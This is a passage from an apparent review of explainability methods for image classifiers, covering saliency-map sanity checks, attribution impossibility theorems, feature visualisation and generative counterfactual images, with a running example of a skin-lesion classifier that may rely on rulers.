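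Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in the sanity checks. If a picture contains one digit on a blank background, the correct map highlights the digit, and so may a random network's map, because there is nothing else to highlight. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from a random network's. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in the random one, so the method does respond to learned weights in some tasks. This gives little reassurance about the lesion classifier, because its photographs typically show one lesion in the middle, much like the images on which the method failed.

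Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that a large change in a saliency map after randomisation does not always mean the map is faithful. They prove that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on these checks, since two unrelated noise patterns are never similar. They also show that randomisation can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. When they randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, many logits stayed close to their old values. A faithful map should then stay similar too. In a different test, they blurred the 30 patches with the highest values in each map and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the input gradient and integrated gradients, although it ranked below both in the sanity checks.

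Binder and colleagues still accept that a map must respond to the network's parameters. They would use the check to detect whether randomising the parameters changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This reading seems right, and it fits *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), which made two methods pass by using the gradients of all the logits and zeroing pixels that did not favour the chosen label over competing labels. Passing did not establish that the resulting maps were correct.

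Researchers still use the check on newer methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its wavelet-based maps change as the layers of a ResNet-18 are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between its transformer's maps before and after randomization, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That inference is too strong, because a map of random noise would also pass the check.

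### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A saliency map can change with the network and still fail to reveal that the network relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler in the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if, when they added it to images of other classes, the network assigned more than 85% of them to the shortcut's class, and as ignoring it if the figure was below 10%.

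They then compared each map of an image containing the tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Images and method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
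| Dogs, input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when it did not. For the dogs, the input gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not rely on it. So a doctor who sees a ruler highlighted can't conclude that the classifier uses it. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

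Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unsuspecting user by computing maps only for images without the tag. They conclude that these maps give no clear warning. This test is harsher than ordinary practice, since a doctor who has never thought about rulers will still see photographs that contain them. Their result for the blurred background is more worrying, because every method revealed the blur poorly, even in images that contained it.

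They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who were not warned about shortcuts, those who saw only a flawed network's predictions gave it a median of 4, and those who also saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave it a median of 3. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network, and warning them about possible shortcuts did not lower their median rating. Only people who were warned and used TCAV, which measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance, rejected the flawed network, with a median of 2.

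*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether attribution scores can be used to infer how a network will respond to a change in one feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The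 theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to that difference.

An example with one feature shows the idea of the proof, because completeness then requires the score to be $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the ruler's visibility is 0.5 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Network A's output always equals the visibility. Network B's output rises from 0 to 0.6 at a visibility of 0.4, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the actual photograph. Both networks give the ruler a score of 0.5, so the score can't distinguish them, even though making the ruler slightly more visible raises A's output and lowers B's.

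The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks are.

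Suppose that a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether a network responds to a feature. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a response that exists, and its specificity is its chance of clearing a network that doesn't respond, each taken for the least favourable network. Under the two assumptions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

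This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce a network like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments changed one pixel at a time, by up to 10% of its range. The theorem also extends to groups of features, so it bears more directly than these experiments on a doctor's question about a whole ruler.

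The input gradient provably gives a reliable estimate of how a small enough change to the input affects the output. In the saturation example, its score of 0 correctly shows that slight changes to the ruler don't affect the output, and the integrated gradients score of 1 correctly gives the effect of replacing the ruler with the baseline. Either score is misleading if a reader takes it to measure the other effect.

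Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer, then running the network on many altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's dependence on a 10-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, if the network's output never changes by more than its input does. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

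*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes this theorem as unsurprising because it amounts to the fact that a simple sum can't capture a complicated function. Its own theorems show that attribution can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, but that scoring groups of features together can avoid the failure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) also attributes the problem to correlation, arguing that no ranking of correlated features can meet three reasonable requirements at once, including faithfulness and stability. In one of its simulations, the order of two features with equal effects flipped about half the time. That evidence comes from tabular data, but features in images can also be correlated, as rulers and ragged borders are in the clinic.

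Researchers have recently responded mostly by asking for clearer assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace familiar failures to choices such as the baseline and the path, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. In their view, an attribution is meaningful only relative to those choices.

### Where, but not what

The doctor needs to know which property of the lesion the classifier responded to, and even a map with well-chosen assumptions doesn't show this. The edge of a lesion has a colour, a shape and a texture, all in the same pixels. Suppose one classifier responds only to the lesion's brown colour and another only to its ragged outline, and both score the photograph 1.5 higher than the baseline. Integrated gradients gives a score of 0 to pixels that a network ignores, so by completeness the lesion's pixels total 1.5 in both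 maps. The scores may be spread differently within the lesion, but a bright edge in either map could mean colour or outline.

Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds up the grids. Suppose that at one position on the edge, a grid for brown colour has the value 3 and a grid for ragged outlines has the value 1. A network with weights of 0.2 for colour and 0.6 for outlines gets $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$. A network with weights of 0.4 and 0 also gets 1.2, entirely from colour. An engineer could inspect the grids separately, but as noted earlier, a filter's pattern often has no name.

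The blurred backgrounds raise the same problem. A perfect saliency map of a classifier that uses this shortcut would highlight the background, but a viewer would probably suspect the grass or the furniture before the blur.

To separate the effect of a lesion's colour from that of its outline, researchers have to change one and keep the other, for instance by showing the classifier the lesion with a smoother edge but the same colour. They can't photograph that altered lesion, which is one reason they turned to generating images.

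## Does an image synthesised for a class show what the network looks for?

An image can be synthesised to give a class a high score without starting from a photograph. If the image for "malignant" fills up with tick marks, an engineer has reason to suspect that the network relies on rulers, even if nobody had thought of that before.

The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many pictures while recording a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at a certain angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the equivalent methods for artificial networks and explains why one might synthesise pictures instead of collecting them. If a unit (a number inside the network, or a class's logit) is high for a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the photograph whether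 the bird or the branch raised it. A synthesised image needs to contain only what raises the number. That would help with the lesion classifier, because the clinic's photographs of malignant lesions usually show a ragged border and a ruler together.

### Climbing the score

The method is called activation maximisation, and researchers often call its results feature visualisations. For class $k$ it looks for the image

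$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( s_k(x) - \lambda R(x) \big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the logit, $R$ is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The computer starts from random pixel values, calculates the slope of the objective with respect to every value, and moves each value a small step $\eta$ uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\left(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x_t} - \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

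The search keeps changing the pixels until the class's logit is high enough. Unlike an adversarial attack, it does not have to keep the image close to an original photograph.

Without the penalty, the synthesised image looks like noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image optimised for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, although a person sees only fine, coloured speckle.

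As in adversarial examples, small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output. Moving every pixel value by one step changed the lesion classifier's lead by almost 2, so 50 steps would change it by about 98 if the slopes stayed the same. The real photograph had a lead of only 1.5. The slopes change along the way, but the gain can still far exceed the lead of any photograph. Each pixel value follows its own slope, and nothing makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the image becomes speckled. The training images contained no such speckle, so the network was never trained to score it low.

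The speckled image correctly shows something the network responds to, but it is of little use to a doctor because no photograph of a lesion looks like it.

### What the penalties do

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes a simple penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values. It produces mostly grey images with a few edges and colour patterns. Other penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. Researchers also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Olah and colleagues published a widely used method in 2017 that combines several of these techniques. *DORA* (2022) explains that this method also reduces noise by adjusting the strengths of wave patterns across the image instead of single pixels.

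These measures make small areas look natural, but not whole pictures. An image for "bell pepper" may show several pieces of pepper scattered about. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin. But the procedure could also cause the scattering, since adding a patch of skin anywhere raises the score and nothing coordinates distant pixels. The picture looks the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

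The choice of score matters too. Maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, tends to produce an image that also scores highly for "impala", which looks similar. The remedy is to maximise the logarithm of the softmax probability, whose slope is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial s_j}{\partial x}$$

The sum subtracts whatever also raises the other classes' scores, so features shared by two classes, like the ruler in the earlier comparison of melanoma and carcinoma, count for less.

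### Searching a generator's latent space

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, stopped adjusting pixels. They took a generator $G$ that turns a latent vector $y$ of 4,096 numbers into an image, and searched for the best vector:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \big( s_k(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert \big)$$

The slopes now run back from the logit through the classifier to the image, then through the generator to the vector. Changing one number in the vector changes many pixels together. The researchers also kept each number within a range based on its values for real photographs. The results were often whole objects in natural colours, such as a single table lamp in the middle of the picture.

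A network does not necessarily respond strongly to a recognisable image. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by which images looked best, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. Montavon and colleagues tried three versions of activation maximisation on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified every resulting image with full certainty, but only the two versions that used a learned model of the data produced sharp, realistic digits.

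The generator also depended on the classifier, because it had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one of CaffeNet's layers. The images it produced looked best for CaffeNet and worse for networks with other designs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the greater depth of those networks could also have reduced image quality by weakening the gradients.

Diffusion models have since made the pictures more realistic. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) use Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. They add no random noise between steps, so the starting noise and the text vectors determine the final image. This lets them calculate how a small change to these inputs would affect the classifier's output, and adjust the starting noise and a separate set of text vectors for each step. The diffusion model needs no retraining, and the method works for any classifier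 whose gradients can be computed.

One of their tests examined four units in the last layer before the logits, all of which responded to some kind of water. The pictures made for each unit showed a different kind. Each unit had an average value between 12.7 and 18.2 on its own pictures, while none of the other three averaged above 2.7 on them. Such fine distinctions are hard to find by looking through photographs.

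But before the search starts, a second network lists the objects in the training photographs that excite the unit most. Stable Diffusion draws each object, and the search starts from the one whose pictures excite the unit most. Much of the scene may therefore be in place before the unit's gradients have changed anything.

### A zebra from a classifier of stripes

The main objection to these pictures, raised in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, is that with a powerful generator it is unclear whether a feature comes from the classifier, the generator or both. The generator must have contributed more to the more realistic pictures.

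Suppose a classifier's zebra logit is 10 times the share of the image covered by black and white stripes, and nothing else affects it. The image with the highest logit is filled with stripes and scores 10. Now suppose the search is limited to images from a generator that has learned to draw photographs of animals and can't fill an image with stripes. The most striped image it can produce is a close view of a zebra, with stripes covering 60% of the picture and a logit of 6. The picture also has ears, a mane and grass, so a viewer would conclude that the classifier recognises zebras. The search could return the same picture for a classifier that did need ears and a mane.

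This removes the advantage that synthesised images were supposed to have over photographs. A generator that has learned that stripes come with manes draws them together, as they appeared in the photographs. One trained on the skin clinic's files may draw a ragged border next to every ruler.

Montavon and colleagues state the problem formally. Suppose the search maximises $\log p(k \mid x) + \log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is a model of how likely an image is. By Bayes' rule this sum equals $\log p(x \mid k)$ plus a constant, so the search finds the most likely image of the class. It can't produce a page of stripes if $p(x)$ is close to zero for that image. In the extreme case, a model that fits its data too closely dominates the sum, and the classifier hardly affects the picture. Montavon and colleagues therefore advise anyone checking a classifier for faults to use a model that is slightly too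 loose, such as one that only favours natural colours. This advice suits the doctor who worries about rulers, although the picture will be uglier. They recommend a closer fit for someone who wants to learn about a class that the network already predicts correctly.

Making an image realistic can limit how strongly it excites a unit. In one example, Augustin and colleagues altered a photograph of a fiddler crab to excite a unit that responds to sand. Their realistic version raised the unit's activation from 2.2 to 5.7. An earlier method reached 9.8, but its picture consisted mostly of artificial patterns.

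In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator forces every picture to look natural. They trained three networks, each with 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered pictures. They cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled the quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then used the same generator to synthesise images for all three. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and blur, so the generator does not make every picture look natural.

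This is good evidence that the classifier can override the generator, but it doesn't settle the zebra case. Those networks had to tell ordinary peppers from cut-up ones, so the arrangement of the parts affected their scores. Arrangement doesn't affect the stripe classifier's score. When a feature doesn't affect the score, the search does not push the image away from what the generator usually draws.

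### Comparing with a reference

Schneider and Vlachos try to separate the two contributions with a different kind of generated image. Their method, ClaDec, runs a photograph through the classifier, records the activations in one layer, and uses a decoder to rebuild the photograph from them. It doesn't maximise anything for an individual image. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the decoder is trained. If the layer has discarded a detail, the decoder can't restore it reliably.

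A decoder also loses detail through its own limitations. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder is trained only to reconstruct the image as accurately as possible. They attribute missing detail to the classifier only if it is absent from ClaDec's reconstruction but present in the reference's. In their handbag example, both reconstructions lack the fine texture, so its absence is not evidence about the classifier. Only the reference preserves the shades of grey, so they conclude that the classifier does not rely on them.

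The method can also show where an error arises. For a handwritten 9 that the network misclassified as a 7, the reconstruction from a middle layer still looked like a 9 with a small gap in its loop. The gap was wider one layer later, and the reconstruction from the last layer was a 7.

The decoder's training objective for an image $X$ with true class $Y$ is to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (X_i - \hat X_i)^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(\hat X), Y\big)$$

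where $\hat X$ is the reconstruction and $C$ the classifier. With $\alpha = 0$ the decoder only tries to match the photograph. A higher $\alpha$ rewards pictures that the classifier labels correctly, even if they look less familiar to people.

When $\alpha = 0$, ClaDec's squared error is smallest if the decoder outputs the average of all the training images that produce the same numbers in the layer. For the stripe classifier, that average is a blurred zebra if zebras are the only striped things in the training data. The reference would rebuild the particular zebra in the photograph, so the comparison would correctly show that the classifier had discarded the animal's pose. But the blurred picture would still have legs, which come from the training data. The comparison is therefore better at showing what the classifier has discarded than what it uses. A layer may also keep information that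 later layers ignore.

Schneider and Vlachos checked the method, ClaDec, by training new classifiers on the reconstructions. Training on pictures rebuilt from the original classifier's numbers should give higher accuracy than training on the reference's pictures, even though the reference's are closer to the originals. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this held for the fifth-last layer of one network, with accuracies of 49% for ClaDec and 43% for the reference. The order reversed for the last layer, which is closest to the decision and so where a doctor would most want the method to work. There, accuracy was 31% for ClaDec and 37% for the reference.

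### Can people predict the network from the pictures?

Two experiments compared synthesised images with ordinary photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier. In each trial, a participant saw pictures that activated one of the network's filters the most and others that activated it the least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly.

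The 10 participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and participants who saw no example pictures did little better. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% and 91% on the same type of trial. People familiar with such networks did no better than others.

So synthesised images carry information about the network. The photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test pictures were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which is a good answer for anyone who will use the lesion classifier on patients. They also made the choice easy by taking the test photographs from opposite extremes, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to everyday performance.

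A follow-up was closer to the doctor's question of what happens if someone covers the ruler. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, recruited 323 people online. Participants saw a photograph that strongly excited a unit, and two copies of it with a square patch covering different places. They had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Different groups saw different example pictures beforehand:

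| Help given | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| No example pictures | 60% |
| Fixed rule: pick the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |

With synthesised images, the recruits scored 7 percentage points higher than with no images, and 4 points higher than a rule that uses no information about the network. Photographs helped just as much. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruits, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. But the patch had a fixed size and shape, and may often have covered only part of what mattered.

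Both studies used the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, which has no learned generator, and concerned units inside the network, not classes. People might do better with pictures from a generator, which are easier to recognise, or worse if they took the zebra's mane for something the network needs.

### A peak far from any photograph

*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports the more basic problem that feature visualisations can be made unrelated to how a network behaves on natural images. Activation maximisation finds the image with the highest score, which may reveal little about how the network scores ordinary photographs. Two lesion classifiers could give identical scores to every photograph a clinic will ever take, yet give their highest scores to completely different images.

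This matters most when the classifier's supplier has something to hide. A clinic that receives a synthesised image with a ragged border and no ruler should not accept it as proof that the classifier ignores rulers. The clinic still has to add rulers to photographs and see whether the scores change.

### Testing the suggestion on photographs

Researchers have nevertheless found real faults by testing what synthesised images suggested. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

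The absence of a bird from the generated images was better evidence of what the network relies on than a bird would have been. The generator could draw birds well, so its images would probably have included one if the network had relied on it. In the zebra example, the mane appeared because the generator usually draws one, so it is weak evidence that the classifier uses manes.

Augustin and colleagues found other faults by searching for images that one classifier assigned to a class with high confidence and another did not. The first classifier was based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and it classified pictures by comparing them with the class names. The second was a conventional ImageNet classifier. The search produced images of waffles that the CLIP classifier labelled "waffle iron", spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon", and stone bridges that it labelled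 "steel arch bridge". The CLIP classifier made the same errors on real images from the web. It also labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's test photographs as steel arch bridges.

A few confirmed cases don't show how often such pictures mislead. Tests on photographs can expose a false suggestion, but they can't supply a suggestion the generator never produced. Augustin and colleagues note that their search can find a problem only if the diffusion model can generate it. If a generator can't draw a ruler beside a lesion, its picture for "malignant" won't contain one, however heavily the classifier relies on rulers.

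## How are counterfactual images generated?

A synthesised class image describes a whole class, but a doctor usually wants to know what in one patient's photograph led to its label. A counterfactual image is a copy of that photograph, edited so that the classifier labels it differently, and the differences between the two images are the explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave this idea its usual mathematical form. Their explanations say that a score was $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and that with other values, everything else being constant, it would have been $p'$. To find those other values for an input $x$, they solve

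$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is a distance between the original and the altered input. Suppose the lesion photograph has a malignant probability of 0.82 and the target is 0.40. If the photograph is left unchanged, the distance is zero and the error term is $0.42^2\lambda$, or about $0.18\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is small, this gives the lowest total. The computer therefore raises $\lambda$ and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

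Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This measure tends to favour changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to explain. Searches from different random starting points can find different counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several of them.

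### Why searching the pixels fails

This search works for a table with a few columns, such as a loan application, but on a photograph it usually finds an adversarial example. In the earlier calculation, each one-step change to a pixel value lowered the lead of malignant by 0.00001, so 150,000 such steps cancel the lead of 1.5. A ruler that covers 5% of the photograph takes up about 9,800 values. Repainting it as skin might change each value by 100 steps, or about 980,000 steps in total, and the label would still be malignant because of the border. The search therefore returns the invisible change, which is much closer to the original photograph.

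Wachter and colleagues describe an adversarial perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggest that adversarially perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They think researchers will need a better description of that space before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about natural images.

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, turn this into a definition. A counterfactual image and an adversarial example both lie within a distance $\delta$ of the original, and the classifier gives both the target label. They differ only in how likely they are under the distribution of real images:

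$$p_{\mathrm{data}}(x') \ge \varepsilon \ \text{ for a counterfactual}, \qquad p_{\mathrm{data}}(x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for an adversarial example}$$

Nobody can calculate $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ for photographs, so researchers substitute a generative model and search only among images it can produce. Nearly every method below therefore has a second network, so the next question is how much of the edit comes from that network.

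### Editing with a GAN

The simplest approach keeps the objective of Wachter and colleagues but searches a generator's latent space instead of the pixels. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2019) did this for handwritten digits with a GAN whose latent vector has only 10 numbers. The digits changed visibly on the way to the new label. For example, a 9 turned into a 0 before becoming a 2 or a 6.

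Liu and colleagues also studied a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits into young and old. Their generator takes a portrait and a list of attributes, such as hair colour and baldness, and redraws the face to match. Age was itself one of the attributes, and the search would have simply changed that, so they fixed it and let the search change the other 12. The edited portraits of three women whom the classifier had labelled young all had eyeglasses. Liu and colleagues then checked the training data and found that eyeglasses were much more common among the people labelled old. The edits had therefore suggested a plausible shortcut that nobody had named beforehand, although the search could only find shortcuts involving attributes on the generator's list.

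Searching takes many steps for every photograph. Progressive exaggeration, a method by Singla and colleagues, instead trains a generator to make the edit in one pass. As *DISSECT* (2021) describes it, the generator $G(x, \alpha)$ receives an image $x$ and the classifier output $\alpha$ that the edited image should have. Training combines three goals:

- A discriminator must be unable to tell the edited images from real ones.
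- The classifier's output for the edited image should match $\alpha$. The training measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, an output of 0.3 costs about 0.03 and an output of 0.8 costs about 0.83.
- If $\alpha$ is the output that the image already has, the generator should return the image unchanged. The penalty is $\lVert x - G(x, f(x))\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute pixel differences.

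A doctor could ask for malignancy probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and watch the photograph change gradually. She would also see what happens before the label changes, which a single counterfactual wouldn't show. But *DISSECT* points out that the method finds only one path to the other label. The series won't contain any other edit that the classifier would respond to.

StylEx, by Lang and colleagues, uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator controls an image through a large set of style values. They train the generator together with the classifier so that the style values capture features that affect the classifier's output. They then look for individual style values that change the output and show how each one affects the image. This could separate the ruler from the border if each had its own style value. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*,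 call the results impressive for datasets with few, similar classes, such as bird species, but object that nobody had shown StylEx to work on ImageNet and that every new classifier needs a newly trained generator.

### The invertible case

A GAN's generator has no built-in inverse, so a researcher has to find a latent vector that reproduces a real photograph before editing it, and some detail may be lost. Invertible networks avoid this problem, and *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mentions two methods that use them. One follows gradients through the latent space, and the other arranges that space so that each class forms a cluster.

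If the classifier is itself an invertible network with a linear last layer, we can work out the edit by hand. Suppose the latent vector has two components, and a positive value of one logit, $w \cdot z + b$, means malignant. Let $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = -1$. A photograph with $z = (-1, 1)$ then has the logit

$$2\times(-1) + 1\times 1 - 1 = -2$$

and the label is benign. We want a logit of 2. For a given length of step, moving in the direction of $w$ raises the logit most. Adding $t\,w$ raises it by

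$$t\,(w\cdot w) = t\,(2^2 + 1^2) = 5t$$

The logit has to rise by 4, so $t = 0.8$. The new vector is $z' = (-1, 1) + 0.8\,(2, 1) = (0.6, 1.8)$, and its logit is $1.2 + 1.8 - 1 = 2$. Running the network backwards turns $z'$ into an image. The classifier maps that image to exactly $z'$ and the logit 2, so no step is approximate.

Both coordinates moved, however. Suppose the first happened to encode the raggedness of the border and the second the visibility of a ruler. The new image would have a more ragged border and a clearer ruler, and a doctor might think that the classifier needed both. It didn't. Moving either coordinate alone also gives a logit of 2:

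| Edit | Change in $z$ | Straight-line length | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 2.4 |
| Border only | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Ruler only | (0, 4) | 4.00 | 4.0 |

The edit to both coordinates is the shortest by straight-line distance, but the edit to the border alone is smaller by the sum of absolute changes, the distance Wachter and colleagues prefer. Whether the ruler appears in the explanation therefore depends on which distance is used.

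### How the classifier steers a diffusion model

Most recent methods use diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, introduced the first of them, DiME. It begins by mixing the photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$u_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ shrinks, so a later $u_t$ contains less of the photograph and more noise. DiME uses a schedule of 200 steps but adds noise only up to step 60, so the picture keeps its layout while the finer details can change.

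The diffusion model then removes the noise one step at a time. For each pixel value it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\Sigma$ for the slightly cleaner image, and draws a value from that range. To steer the picture towards another label, DiME shifts the mean:

$$u_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(u_t) - \Sigma(u_t)\,\nabla_{u_t} L,\; \Sigma(u_t)\big)$$

The loss $L$ falls when the classifier gives the target label a higher probability and rises when the picture differs more from the original. $\nabla_{u_t} L$ is the gradient of this loss with respect to the noisy image, so subtracting it lowers the loss.

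The difficulty is that the classifier has never seen noisy images, so its output for $u_t$ means little. At each step, DiME therefore lets the diffusion model finish removing the noise without steering, which gives a clean image $\hat x_t$, and applies the classifier to that. Calculating the slope back through all these extra denoising steps would take too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues use a shortcut. In the mixing formula above, a change in the clean image changes the noisy one by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times as much, so they take

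$$\nabla_{u_t} L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat x_t} L$$

Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.64 and the slope at one pixel of the clean image is −4. The slope for the noisy image is then $-4/0.8 = -5$. If the diffusion model predicted a mean of 0.40 with a variance of 0.01, the steered mean is $0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45$. The classifier has made this pixel slightly brighter than the diffusion model alone would have. The next denoising step starts from the altered image, so the diffusion model can adjust the surrounding pixels to fit the change.

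If the label hasn't changed by the end, DiME starts again with more weight on the classifier, going from 8 to 10 and then to 15. It is slow because each of the 60 steps needs its own denoising run, which adds up to about 1,800 passes through the diffusion model per attempt.

### Keeping the gradient from cheating

A diffusion model does not fully solve the problem of adversarial examples. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues found that when an ordinary ImageNet classifier steers the process, the label changes but the image hardly does. Their method, DVCE, uses a robust classifier as a guide, meaning one trained to resist small adversarial changes. The gradients of a robust classifier tend to form visible patterns, such as stripes, while those of an ordinary classifier look like noise.

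DVCE uses the robust classifier's gradient but keeps it within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under study, because the explanation is supposed to be about that classifier. If the angle between the two gradients is larger, DVCE projects the robust classifier's gradient onto a cone of 30 degrees around the studied classifier's gradient. A small enough step in any direction inside the cone still raises the target class's score in the studied classifier. At the edge of the cone, a step of length 1 moves 0.87 (the cosine of 30 degrees) along the studied classifier's gradient and 0.5 (the sine) sideways, in a direction determined by the robust classifier's gradient.

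DVCE also scales the gradient and the distance penalty to fixed lengths before combining them, so the same settings work for many images and classifiers. And it saves time by estimating the clean image in a single calculation. The diffusion model predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in $u_t$, and rearranging the mixing formula gives

$$\hat x_t = \frac{u_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

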